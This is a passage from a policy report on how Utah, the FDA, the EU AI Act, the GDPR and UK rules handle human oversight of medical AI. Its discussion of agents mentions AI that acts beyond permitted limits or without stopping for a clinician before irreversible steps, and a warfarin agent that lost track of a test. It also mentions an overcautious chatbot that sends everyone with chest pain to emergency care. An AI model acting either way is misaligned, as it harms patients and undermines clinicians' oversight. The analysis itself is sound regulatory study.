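Utah has also approved Legion Health and August AI to renew existing prescriptions. Legion's system has to escalate if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have joined the experiment.

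Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its AI can diagnose acne and write a first prescription. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that two physicians will independently approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions. For up to 500 more patients, a physician will review every case after the AI prescribes, at least weekly. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. Even if none of the first 100 patients has a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. That risk may be tolerable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but it would not be for blood thinners.

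Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which approving one narrow use quickly leads to wider ones. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that she considers most of the drugs Doctronic renews low risk but expects AI's role to grow beyond what people first envisioned. Utah has asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Trying a low-risk use first is sensible, as long as each new use requires its own evidence.

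Arizona, Texas and Delaware have also created sandboxes, and ABC News lists Wyoming among the states waiving rules for AI. Doctronic has held talks with Arizona and Wyoming. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have instead proposed licensing AI medical services, which would replace temporary waivers with permanent standards. A bill by Senator Ted Cruz would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the health law firm Hooper Lundy.

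## United States rules on decision support software

Whether Doctronic needs the FDA's permission depends on whether its software is a medical device, as it does for most of the systems described so far. The maker of a device normally has to submit evidence to the FDA before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a device, so the FDA doesn't review that software.

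### The four criteria

The exclusion covers software that meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or a pattern of sensor measurements.
2. It works with medical information, such as diagnoses, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, or gives her recommendations about them.
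4. It enables her to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she relies mainly on her own judgment.

FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes the full text. Under this guidance, a single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose sensor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device even if it only sends a doctor a suggestion.

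Independent review matters most for autonomy because the law uses it to test whether a person is really making the decision. The FDA recommends telling the clinician what the software is for, what patient information it needs, and how its developers built and tested it. For each patient, the software should also show how it reached the recommendation and which data were missing.

One of the FDA's examples is software that reads a woman's record and latest mammogram report, then lists follow-up options for her doctor. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. But the doctor can't see which items in the record it used, how breast density or ethnicity varied among the training cases, or which factors produced the list. The FDA therefore considers the software a medical device. An otherwise identical product that disclosed this information could avoid FDA review.

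The criterion encourages openness, but it only requires that a clinician be able to check a recommendation. A developer could supply everything the FDA asks for without any clinician reading it, and the physicians in the Pakistani trial missed planted errors even though they had the whole case in front of them. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the criterion.

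### A reminder, an alert and advice to a patient

Three of the FDA's examples show how the criteria work. One program reminds a doctor that a patient with diabetes is due for an HbA1c test. Another analyses hourly blood oxygen and heart rate readings and alerts a clinician if the patient is deteriorating. The third calculates a patient's mealtime insulin dose from the glucose, carbohydrate and exercise she reports.

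| Criterion | Test reminder | Deterioration alert | Insulin advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Met | Not met: hourly readings form a pattern | Met |
| Works with medical information | Met | Not met | Met |
| Gives a professional recommendations without directing her | Met | Not met: the output is too specific | Not met: the user is a patient |
| Allows independent review | Met if the software shows its basis | Not met: too urgent | Not met: too urgent |
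| Is it a device? | No | Yes | Yes |

The deterioration alert would still be a device if it used only the vital signs that nurses record on their rounds. Those readings usually don't count as a pattern, but the decision would be just as urgent. For the same reason, the devices the FDA lists include software that detects sepsis from a patient's record and sends an alert. The FDA cleared one such product, Bayesian Health's sepsis monitor, in May 2026.

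Software that advises patients is a device even if the decision is not urgent and the software explains its advice well, because the exclusion covers only software for healthcare professionals. The FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some of these products and for some wellness products.

The FDA's list of functions that can qualify for the exclusion includes drug interaction and allergy warnings, which clinicians override more than almost any others. Each warning is easy to check because a doctor can look up the interaction. But the criteria concern whether she can check an individual warning, and the FDA doesn't have to consider how many of the 50 warnings she may get in a day will be useful.

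The reminder and the deterioration alert are both advisory systems, at level A1 on Liu and Liu's scale, but they fall on opposite sides of the legal boundary. The boundary therefore separates systems within A1, well below the level at which a clinician stops approving each action.

### When only one option is appropriate

Critics complained that the FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, added conditions Congress had not written. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that they included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee. One dispute concerned software that names a single diagnosis or treatment. The FDA considers this a directive to the clinician, but it considers a list of options to be support for her judgment.

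The agency kept that interpretation in January 2026 but added an exception. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the FDA will exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it won't enforce its device requirements.

If a guideline lists three antibiotics for an infection and the patient is allergic to two, a program that names only the third is more useful than one that adds a dangerous alternative to make a list. The exception removes the incentive to add one in such cases.

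The FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", so if two drugs work equally well, a developer could argue that only the one with fewer side effects is appropriate. The FDA's examples don't settle the question. They include a program that recommends a specific antibiotic, another that assigns patients with chronic back pain to a single course of care, and a score for the risk of future heart problems, which doesn't involve a choice among options.

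The FDA allows software to give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". But a disease with a probability of 2% may still be worth testing for. If missing it is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary test, the formula used for sepsis alerts gives a testing threshold of 1%. A developer that omitted every diagnosis with a probability below 5% would leave out some that a careful doctor would want to rule out.

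A single answer also gives the clinician nothing to compare it with, which may strengthen automation bias. The FDA's only safeguard is that a professional should review and finalize the output.

Enforcement discretion gives developers less security than the exclusion does. Software that meets all four criteria is outside the definition of a device, but software under enforcement discretion is still a device, and the FDA could resume enforcing the device requirements without a new law.

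### Urgency and automation bias

The FDA says automation bias can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the software didn't prompt her. The agency reasons that both errors are more likely when she has to act quickly, because she has no time to weigh other information. Software for urgent decisions therefore can't meet the independent-review criterion, however clear its explanations are.

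In the 2022 guidance, the FDA treated urgency as a reason to think software was directing the clinician. It now considers urgency mainly when assessing independent review. On 29 January 2026, three weeks after releasing the new guidance, it reissued the document to remove a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

A small change in what a program predicts can change how the FDA regulates it. The FDA will exercise enforcement discretion over the heart-risk score if the score predicts future events in general, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The agency also counts a program as a device if it uses daily readings from a wearable to predict that a patient will need hospital care for heart failure. The FDA does not specify how many hours or days make a decision urgent.

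The FDA is probably right that urgency makes review worse, although the only source it cites on automation bias is a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. But having time doesn't guarantee good review, and the time available depends on the clinic's workload, which the developer doesn't control. Clinicians may consider a recommendation for ten minutes in one clinic and five seconds in another, but the software has the same legal status in both.

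### Two axes for generative AI

The four criteria separate devices from other software but don't rank devices by risk. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper describing a possible way to rank devices that use generative AI, which accepts open-ended questions and can answer the same question differently each time. The paper is neither final nor draft guidance. The FDA's accompanying page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper changes no policy and sets no expectations for evidence. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

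One axis describes how independently the software acts, in four steps:

- non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future heart problem;
- action-directing information, such as telling someone to seek emergency care;
- action under a clinician's supervision;
- fully autonomous action.

The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

Innolitics compares the risk of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The software is equally autonomous in both cases, but a wrong stroke treatment can cause fatal bleeding.

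The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive. For example, a chatbot might tell a woman that her chest pain is probably a strained muscle, that she can wait until Monday, and that she should talk to her doctor. If she waits, she has followed its advice, and the disclaimer hasn't protected her. The FDA would also look at realistic conversations as a whole, since a chatbot might start by explaining what potassium does and end by telling the user to skip a tablet.

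Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA links a user's ability to evaluate an output to the independent-review criterion. Patients are less able than clinicians to evaluate outputs, so the same function may carry more risk when patients use it. Innolitics reports that this could move a product up the consequence axis. Strictly, a user's inability to check the advice makes harm more likely rather than more severe, but the chart has only two axes, and the other doesn't fit better.

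The activity axis is also based on the assumption that supervision makes software safer, but "supervised action" could describe a doctor who studies each order or one who signs 400 orders in a morning.

### Testing software as if it were a doctor

Nobody can test every question that users might ask a language model. The FDA points out that medical schools have the same problem with students, and suggests evaluating software in a similar way, through what it calls a competency-based approach, with an exam followed by supervised practice.

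The exam, or benchmarking, would cover up to ten areas, depending on the device's purpose and risk. According to Innolitics, these areas include recognizing emergencies, staying within the intended use, converting units, and giving consistent answers when a question is rephrased. Excessive caution would also count as failure. A chatbot that sent everyone with chest pain to an emergency department would never miss a heart attack, but it would fill the department with people who didn't need emergency care.

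The developer would have to test the finished product, since the instructions and safeguards around a language model can change its answers. Public test questions are also a problem because the model may have been trained on them, in which case a high score would partly measure memorization.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, has five possible forms, in rising order of rigour:

1. testing the software on past patients' data;
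2. running it silently in a clinic;
3. having trained actors play patients;
4. having clinicians judge its answers in real cases;
5. running a prospective study.

The FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study. The Penda trial shows that good ratings from clinicians don't guarantee better outcomes for patients.

The FDA also has to decide what counts as a pass. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two possible standards from the paper, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and the performance of a median clinician. Half of clinicians do worse than the median, so a device that matched it could help many patients. But copies of a program, unlike doctors, all make the same mistakes, so a device could match the median overall and still give bad advice to nearly everyone with kidney failure. The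 FDA would test how performance varies among groups of patients, which should reveal such a problem if the groups are large enough.

For advisory systems, the FDA suggests that it may be right to assess how the clinician and the device perform together. This would directly test whether clinicians who can check the software use it well, as the independent-review criterion assumes.

Language models could also grade the exam, but the FDA would expect them to meet the same independence standards as human graders. Experts would still need to grade a sample, since independent models can make the same mistakes.

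### Human checkpoints for agents

An agent carries out a series of steps and can use other software to do so. Benchmarking would test whether it plans within its permitted limits, detects when a tool has failed, and stops for a human check before doing anything irreversible. For example, a heart failure agent might look up a potassium result and book another blood test by itself, but wait for a clinician before sending a new prescription.

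Whether an action is reversible can depend on how quickly someone notices it. For example, a clinician can cancel a prescription only until the patient takes the first tablet. Several reversible steps can also cause serious harm together, so a checkpoint before each irreversible action might never have stopped the warfarin agent that failed to keep track of a postponed test. But a checkpoint before every trivial step would recreate alert fatigue.

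The FDA has not proposed separate rules for agents. It asks whether agents need extra testing because they use tools, carry out long chains of actions and leave fewer opportunities for human review. Some agents may not be medical devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

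The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if the developer monitors it closely afterwards. The developer could repeat the benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorized, strongly supports the idea. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the software on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Its clients would also save money, since they could start selling before paying for most of the evidence. The argument about versions is a good one, because a device may rely on another company's language model, which that company can change after the FDA has authorized the device.

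The drawback is that patients are exposed to errors the FDA might have found earlier. Suppose a device makes a serious error in 0.5% of cases. A test of 300 cases has a 22% chance of finding none, while a test of 1,500 would almost certainly find at least one. If the device passes the smaller test and 20,000 patients use it in the first month, about 100 will get a serious error. If clinicians monitor the device by reviewing 2% of those cases, they have an 87% chance of seeing at least one error, provided they recognize it, but only after these patients have been exposed.

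Patients also go without a good device during a longer study. Allowing earlier use therefore makes most sense where a wrong output does limited harm and the developer can withdraw the software quickly, and it is a poor choice for autonomous stroke treatment.

The evidence for existing devices is already thin. By a 2026 count, the FDA had authorized 1,357 AI devices, and researchers had tested only three of them on patient-centred outcomes, such as survival or quality of life. The others may still be useful. A program that measures a tumour, for example, can help a radiologist simply by measuring accurately. But the benefit of an alert or a recommendation depends on what people do next, so testing its accuracy isn't enough to show that it helps.

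According to FDA Law Blog, the FDA has offered a similar trade before, in guidance on weighing devices' benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The blog also says the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers. Without a way to compel monitoring or stop sales when results are poor, the FDA would be giving up evidence for a promise of monitoring that it couldn't enforce.

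### The TEMPO pilot

One FDA programme already lets some devices reach patients before authorization. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reported in September that four companies, Cadence, Limbic, Dexcom and SonderMind, were joining a generative AI pilot. The programme appears to be TEMPO, which is both broader and more restricted than the headline suggests.

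According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, TEMPO is open to digital health devices in general and has no special terms for generative AI. The FDA began taking expressions of interest in January 2026, months before the discussion paper. *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot* (Reuter, 2026) reported the first selection in July.

TEMPO works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare programme that pays for continuing care of conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. A company can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements while the company supplies a device for that care. These can include authorization before sale and rules on informed consent and ethics review. The device must be for use with clinician-supervised treatment and must not have the potential for serious risk to patients. The FDA expects to choose up to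 about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

The companies still need authorization eventually, and the FDA expects them to collect data during the pilot and use it to apply. It suggests that applicants provide evidence of safety and a reasonable expectation of benefit, along with plans to limit risks and report problems. Reports might come every six months, which could be too slow for a fault that affects many patients at once. A company that sells the device for the same purpose outside ACCESS still needs ordinary authorization.

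TEMPO could produce useful data on safety and how people use the devices, but evidence of benefit will be harder to get. People often seek help for depression or pain when their symptoms are at their worst, so many improve whatever treatment they receive. Suppose 50% of users improve and the company's target is 40%. The device would meet its target, but it would have achieved nothing if 50% of similar patients improved without it. The FDA asks for performance goals and a statistical plan, and a good plan would include a comparison group.

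### Replies to the discussion paper

The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The AMA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to unclear boundaries. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the Chamber called the two axes "a meaningful conceptual advance" but asked the FDA to refine them. It also asked the agency to make clear that "device" excludes software outside the legal definition.

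This objection has merit, because the two axes rank risk but don't determine whether a product is a device. Covington also points out that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence it would want for each combination of independence and consequence, or how the axes relate to its existing three classes of device. A developer could therefore place its chatbot correctly on the chart and still not know whether it needs a trial.

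FDA Law Blog raises the more basic problem that the FDA discusses testing at length without explaining how to write a specification for software whose answers vary. A manufacturer normally specifies what a device should do, then tests whether it does it.

The telemedicine group ATA Action wants manufacturers to be accountable for their products (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). The group also supports letting developers agree on future changes with the FDA in advance, as UpDoc did, and calls for joint federal and state sandboxes. A joint sandbox could avoid the uncertainty over federal law in Utah's pilot.

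Formal guidance could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance documents came years later. However, the FDA accepted the first plans for future changes to a device in 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorized such plans. Developers of generative AI may likewise learn from the next few products the FDA clears what evidence it wants.

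## European rules on human oversight of medical AI

The FDA can leave drug-interaction warnings unregulated if clinicians can check them. The European Union has no such exclusion, and its Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that prescribing software that checks for drug interactions is a medical device. Software that gives advice about a particular patient therefore usually falls under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), even if a doctor carefully reviews its output. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including human oversight. Those duties start in August 2028 for medical devices.

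### Classifying a sepsis alert

The MDR has four risk classes: I (low), IIa, IIb and III (high). The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would reform the MDR, explains that the class determines whether a manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organization that assesses devices before sale. Software in class IIa or higher needs one.

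Under Rule 11 of the MDR, the risk class of software depends on how much harm could result from decisions based on its information. Suppose a company sells software that reads ward patients' vital signs and blood tests and alerts a nurse when the risk of sepsis passes 5%.

1. The software predicts a disease in a particular patient, so it is a medical device.
2. Staff use the alert to decide on tests and treatment, which puts it in class IIa or higher.
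3. A wrong decision about sepsis can kill, so a literal reading of Rule 11 would put the alert in class III. But guidance from the EU's national regulators also considers how much the software contributes to the decision, which makes class IIb more likely.
4. A class IIb device needs a notified body, so the AI Act treats the alert as high-risk.

Under that guidance, the class for a life-threatening condition changes with the software's role:

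| What the sepsis software does | Likely class |
|---|---|
| Shows a score beside other results | IIa |
| Alerts a nurse to assess the patient | IIb |
| Diagnoses sepsis or orders antibiotics by itself | III |

The class therefore tends to rise with autonomy, even though Rule 11 doesn't mention autonomy. But the class depends on the purpose the manufacturer states, so the software stays in class IIb even if nurses at one hospital start antibiotics whenever the alert sounds.

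### What overseers must be able to do

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to supply a system that lets its overseers:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected results;
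- stay aware of their own possible automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or ignore, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

The EU AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, not that they show they resist it. In the Pakistani trial, even physicians trained in AI followed planted errors.

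*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle human oversight requirements. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but needs an experiment to find out whether a tired doctor notices a wrong recommendation. The paper adds that several countries outside the EU, including Argentina and South Africa, already have looser rules on keeping people involved in AI-driven decisions.

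### The manufacturer's duties and the hospital's

Article 14 lets a manufacturer build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both. For the sepsis alert, the manufacturer might display the readings behind each score and tell hospitals to check a sample of patients who had no alert.

Article 26 sets the duties of "deployers", the organizations that use a system, such as hospitals. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a hospital must follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities.

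Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the division of responsibility for automation bias asymmetric. Article 14 names the bias in the manufacturer's duties, but Article 26, which covers the hospital's duties, doesn't mention it. Yet the hospital, not the manufacturer, decides how many cases each reviewer gets.

Article 26 also sets no minimum review time or maximum workload. A hospital could assign a well-trained nurse to approve 400 dose changes in a morning and claim to have met its oversight duty. A regulator could reply that "necessary support" includes enough time, but Utah's draft law is clearer because it rejects review by someone too overloaded to judge each case.

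Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires that people be told when a system is helping to make decisions about them, but only for uses listed in Annex III. That list includes emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general, so a ward patient has no right under Article 26 to know that software flagged her for sepsis.

### Does someone have to approve each case?

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each output. It calls for oversight that matches the system's risks, autonomy and context, which would make little sense if every system had to wait for approval. The article requires approval for only one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Because lawmakers wrote this requirement for that use alone, they evidently didn't intend it to apply to other systems.

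Giorgetti and colleagues read the law more strictly, arguing that clinical decision support can't be fully autonomous under the AI Act because physicians must oversee it. They are right if "fully autonomous" means that nobody supervises the system or can stop it. But oversight doesn't necessarily require a physician to approve each diagnosis. Article 14 requires at least a human on the loop, and leaves open whether the risks call for one in the loop.

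### An alert, a pump and an overnight agent

A sepsis alert that a nurse sees for a few seconds can probably satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act. She can learn its limits beforehand, dismiss it with a click and rely on ordinary care if the hospital turns it off. But when the system misses a case, she has no alert to override. To find missed cases, the hospital needs someone other than the bedside nurse to compare the alerts with later diagnoses.

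An insulin pump that doses every five minutes can comply with the Act's oversight rules without anyone approving the doses, as long as its user can stop the automation safely. Control-IQ can fall back on its programmed rates, but the iLet has none, so its stop procedure would need to include a workable backup plan. However, a pump that follows only fixed rules written by people may not count as an AI system under the Act. A patient who uses her own pump at home also isn't a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use, so almost all the duties fall on the manufacturer.

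Oversight is hardest when an agent changes heart drugs overnight. Article 14 requires that someone be able to oversee the agent effectively whenever it is in use, even at 3 a.m., but sets no response time. Suppose the agent makes 40 changes overnight, all taking effect at breakfast, and a nurse arrives at 8 a.m. to check them. Some patients will already have taken the new dose, which she can't reverse. If non-urgent changes took effect at noon instead, she could check all 40 by 10 a.m. at three minutes each. Urgent changes can't wait, so the hospital would also need a clinician on call with the authority to stop the agent.

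### Solely automated decisions

EU data protection law already applies and can require more human involvement than the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July, confirms that the Act leaves the GDPR's protections intact.

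Article 22 does not cover an ordinary sepsis alert, because a clinician decides what to do. It would probably cover software that ordered antibiotics without a clinician, since the treatment could significantly affect the patient's health. A single five-minute insulin adjustment is less likely to be covered, although a long series of them might be.

European data protection authorities say that a reviewer's signature doesn't take a decision outside Article 22 unless the reviewer has real influence, including the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice went further and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a hospital's risk score might count if doctors almost always follow it, but it is uncertain how far courts would extend that reasoning to medicine.

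The exceptions to Article 22 are narrower for health data. A hospital needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and suitable safeguards in either case. A patient who consents can still ask for a person to intervene, give her own view and contest the decision. Consent could work for an outpatient whose software adjusts her blood pressure tablets. A delirious patient with sepsis can't consent, so a hospital that wanted software to treat him without a clinician would need a law allowing it.

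### The timetable in December 2026

The high-risk rules for medical devices were due to apply in August 2027. The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to August 2028 because standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new date.

| Date | What applies or is due |
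|---|---|
| February 2025 | Duty to support staff's AI literacy, which the Omnibus later softened |
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws such as the MDR |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for medical devices, including Articles 14 and 26 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

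Systems already on sale before August 2028 are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. New copies of an unchanged model are exempt too. If a private hospital bought an old sepsis alert in 2029, neither the manufacturer nor the hospital would have duties under Article 14 or 26. The exemption spares useful products from sudden withdrawal but also gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid major improvements. It is unclear whether refitting a model to a hospital's own patients, as sites using Epic's second sepsis model did, would count as a significant change.

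### Should medical devices leave the high-risk rules?

In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The high-risk requirements would then apply only if the Commission added them through further legislation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that the Commission would have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when doing so.

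The Omnibus negotiators rejected the same move for medical devices in May 2026, according to Taylor Wessing, although they accepted it for machinery. Gleiss Lutz concluded that the exemption would not happen. But in September, TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned that the separate reform of the MDR could still remove devices from the AI Act. The European Parliament's health committee has kept most of the Commission's reform proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The member states adopted their own position on 8 December, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.

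Manufacturers want a single set of rules. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues for applying the AI requirements through existing device law, and Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* warns that complying with both the AI Act and device law would delay products. Such delays can harm patients. The Commission's own evaluation also found that device law already imposes high and often disproportionate costs.

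TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organizations, objects that the member states' position would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. It would rather reduce testing for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety. Manufacturers pay for assessments and testing organizations sell them, so both have a financial interest in the outcome.

The complaint about duplication is strongest for paperwork such as risk management files, but the AI Act already lets manufacturers combine much of it with their MDR documents. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some of the manufacturer's duties, including those under Article 14, where device law gives equal protection. Equal protection would be hard to show for automation bias, because the MDR covers usability and user error but doesn't mention over-reliance on software.

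A bigger problem is that moving medical devices to Section B would also remove Article 26, which requires hospitals to assign competent overseers. The MDR mainly regulates manufacturers. For machinery, the Commission has to carry over requirements for AI systems and their manufacturers, but not Article 26. If medical devices followed the same model, manufacturers might still have to make oversight possible, but hospitals would have no AI Act duty to assign anyone competent to do it. Keeping Article 26 would preserve that duty without making manufacturers certify anything twice.

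Devices could also leave the high-risk rules without moving to Section B. The Commission's proposal would put some software in lower risk classes. Software that fell to class I would no longer need assessment by a notified body, so it would stop being high-risk unless Annex III listed its use.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI under device rules based on older EU law. These rules put much software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products. The MHRA plans to move riskier software into higher classes. Northern Ireland still follows the EU's device rules.

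Britain's medical device regulator, the MHRA, has been testing AI devices with their developers in a sandbox called AI Airlock since 2024. In 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for AI in healthcare. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that in October 2026 British and American regulators discussed rules better suited to generative AI.

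Hospitals in England already have a duty somewhat like the one in Article 26. An NHS standard, DCB0160, requires organizations that deploy health software to assess and manage its clinical risks, though it isn't specific to AI and doesn't set out what an overseer must be able to do. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the general restrictions on automated decisions but kept strict limits for health data. It treats a decision as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved, so a routine signature may not be enough in Britain either.
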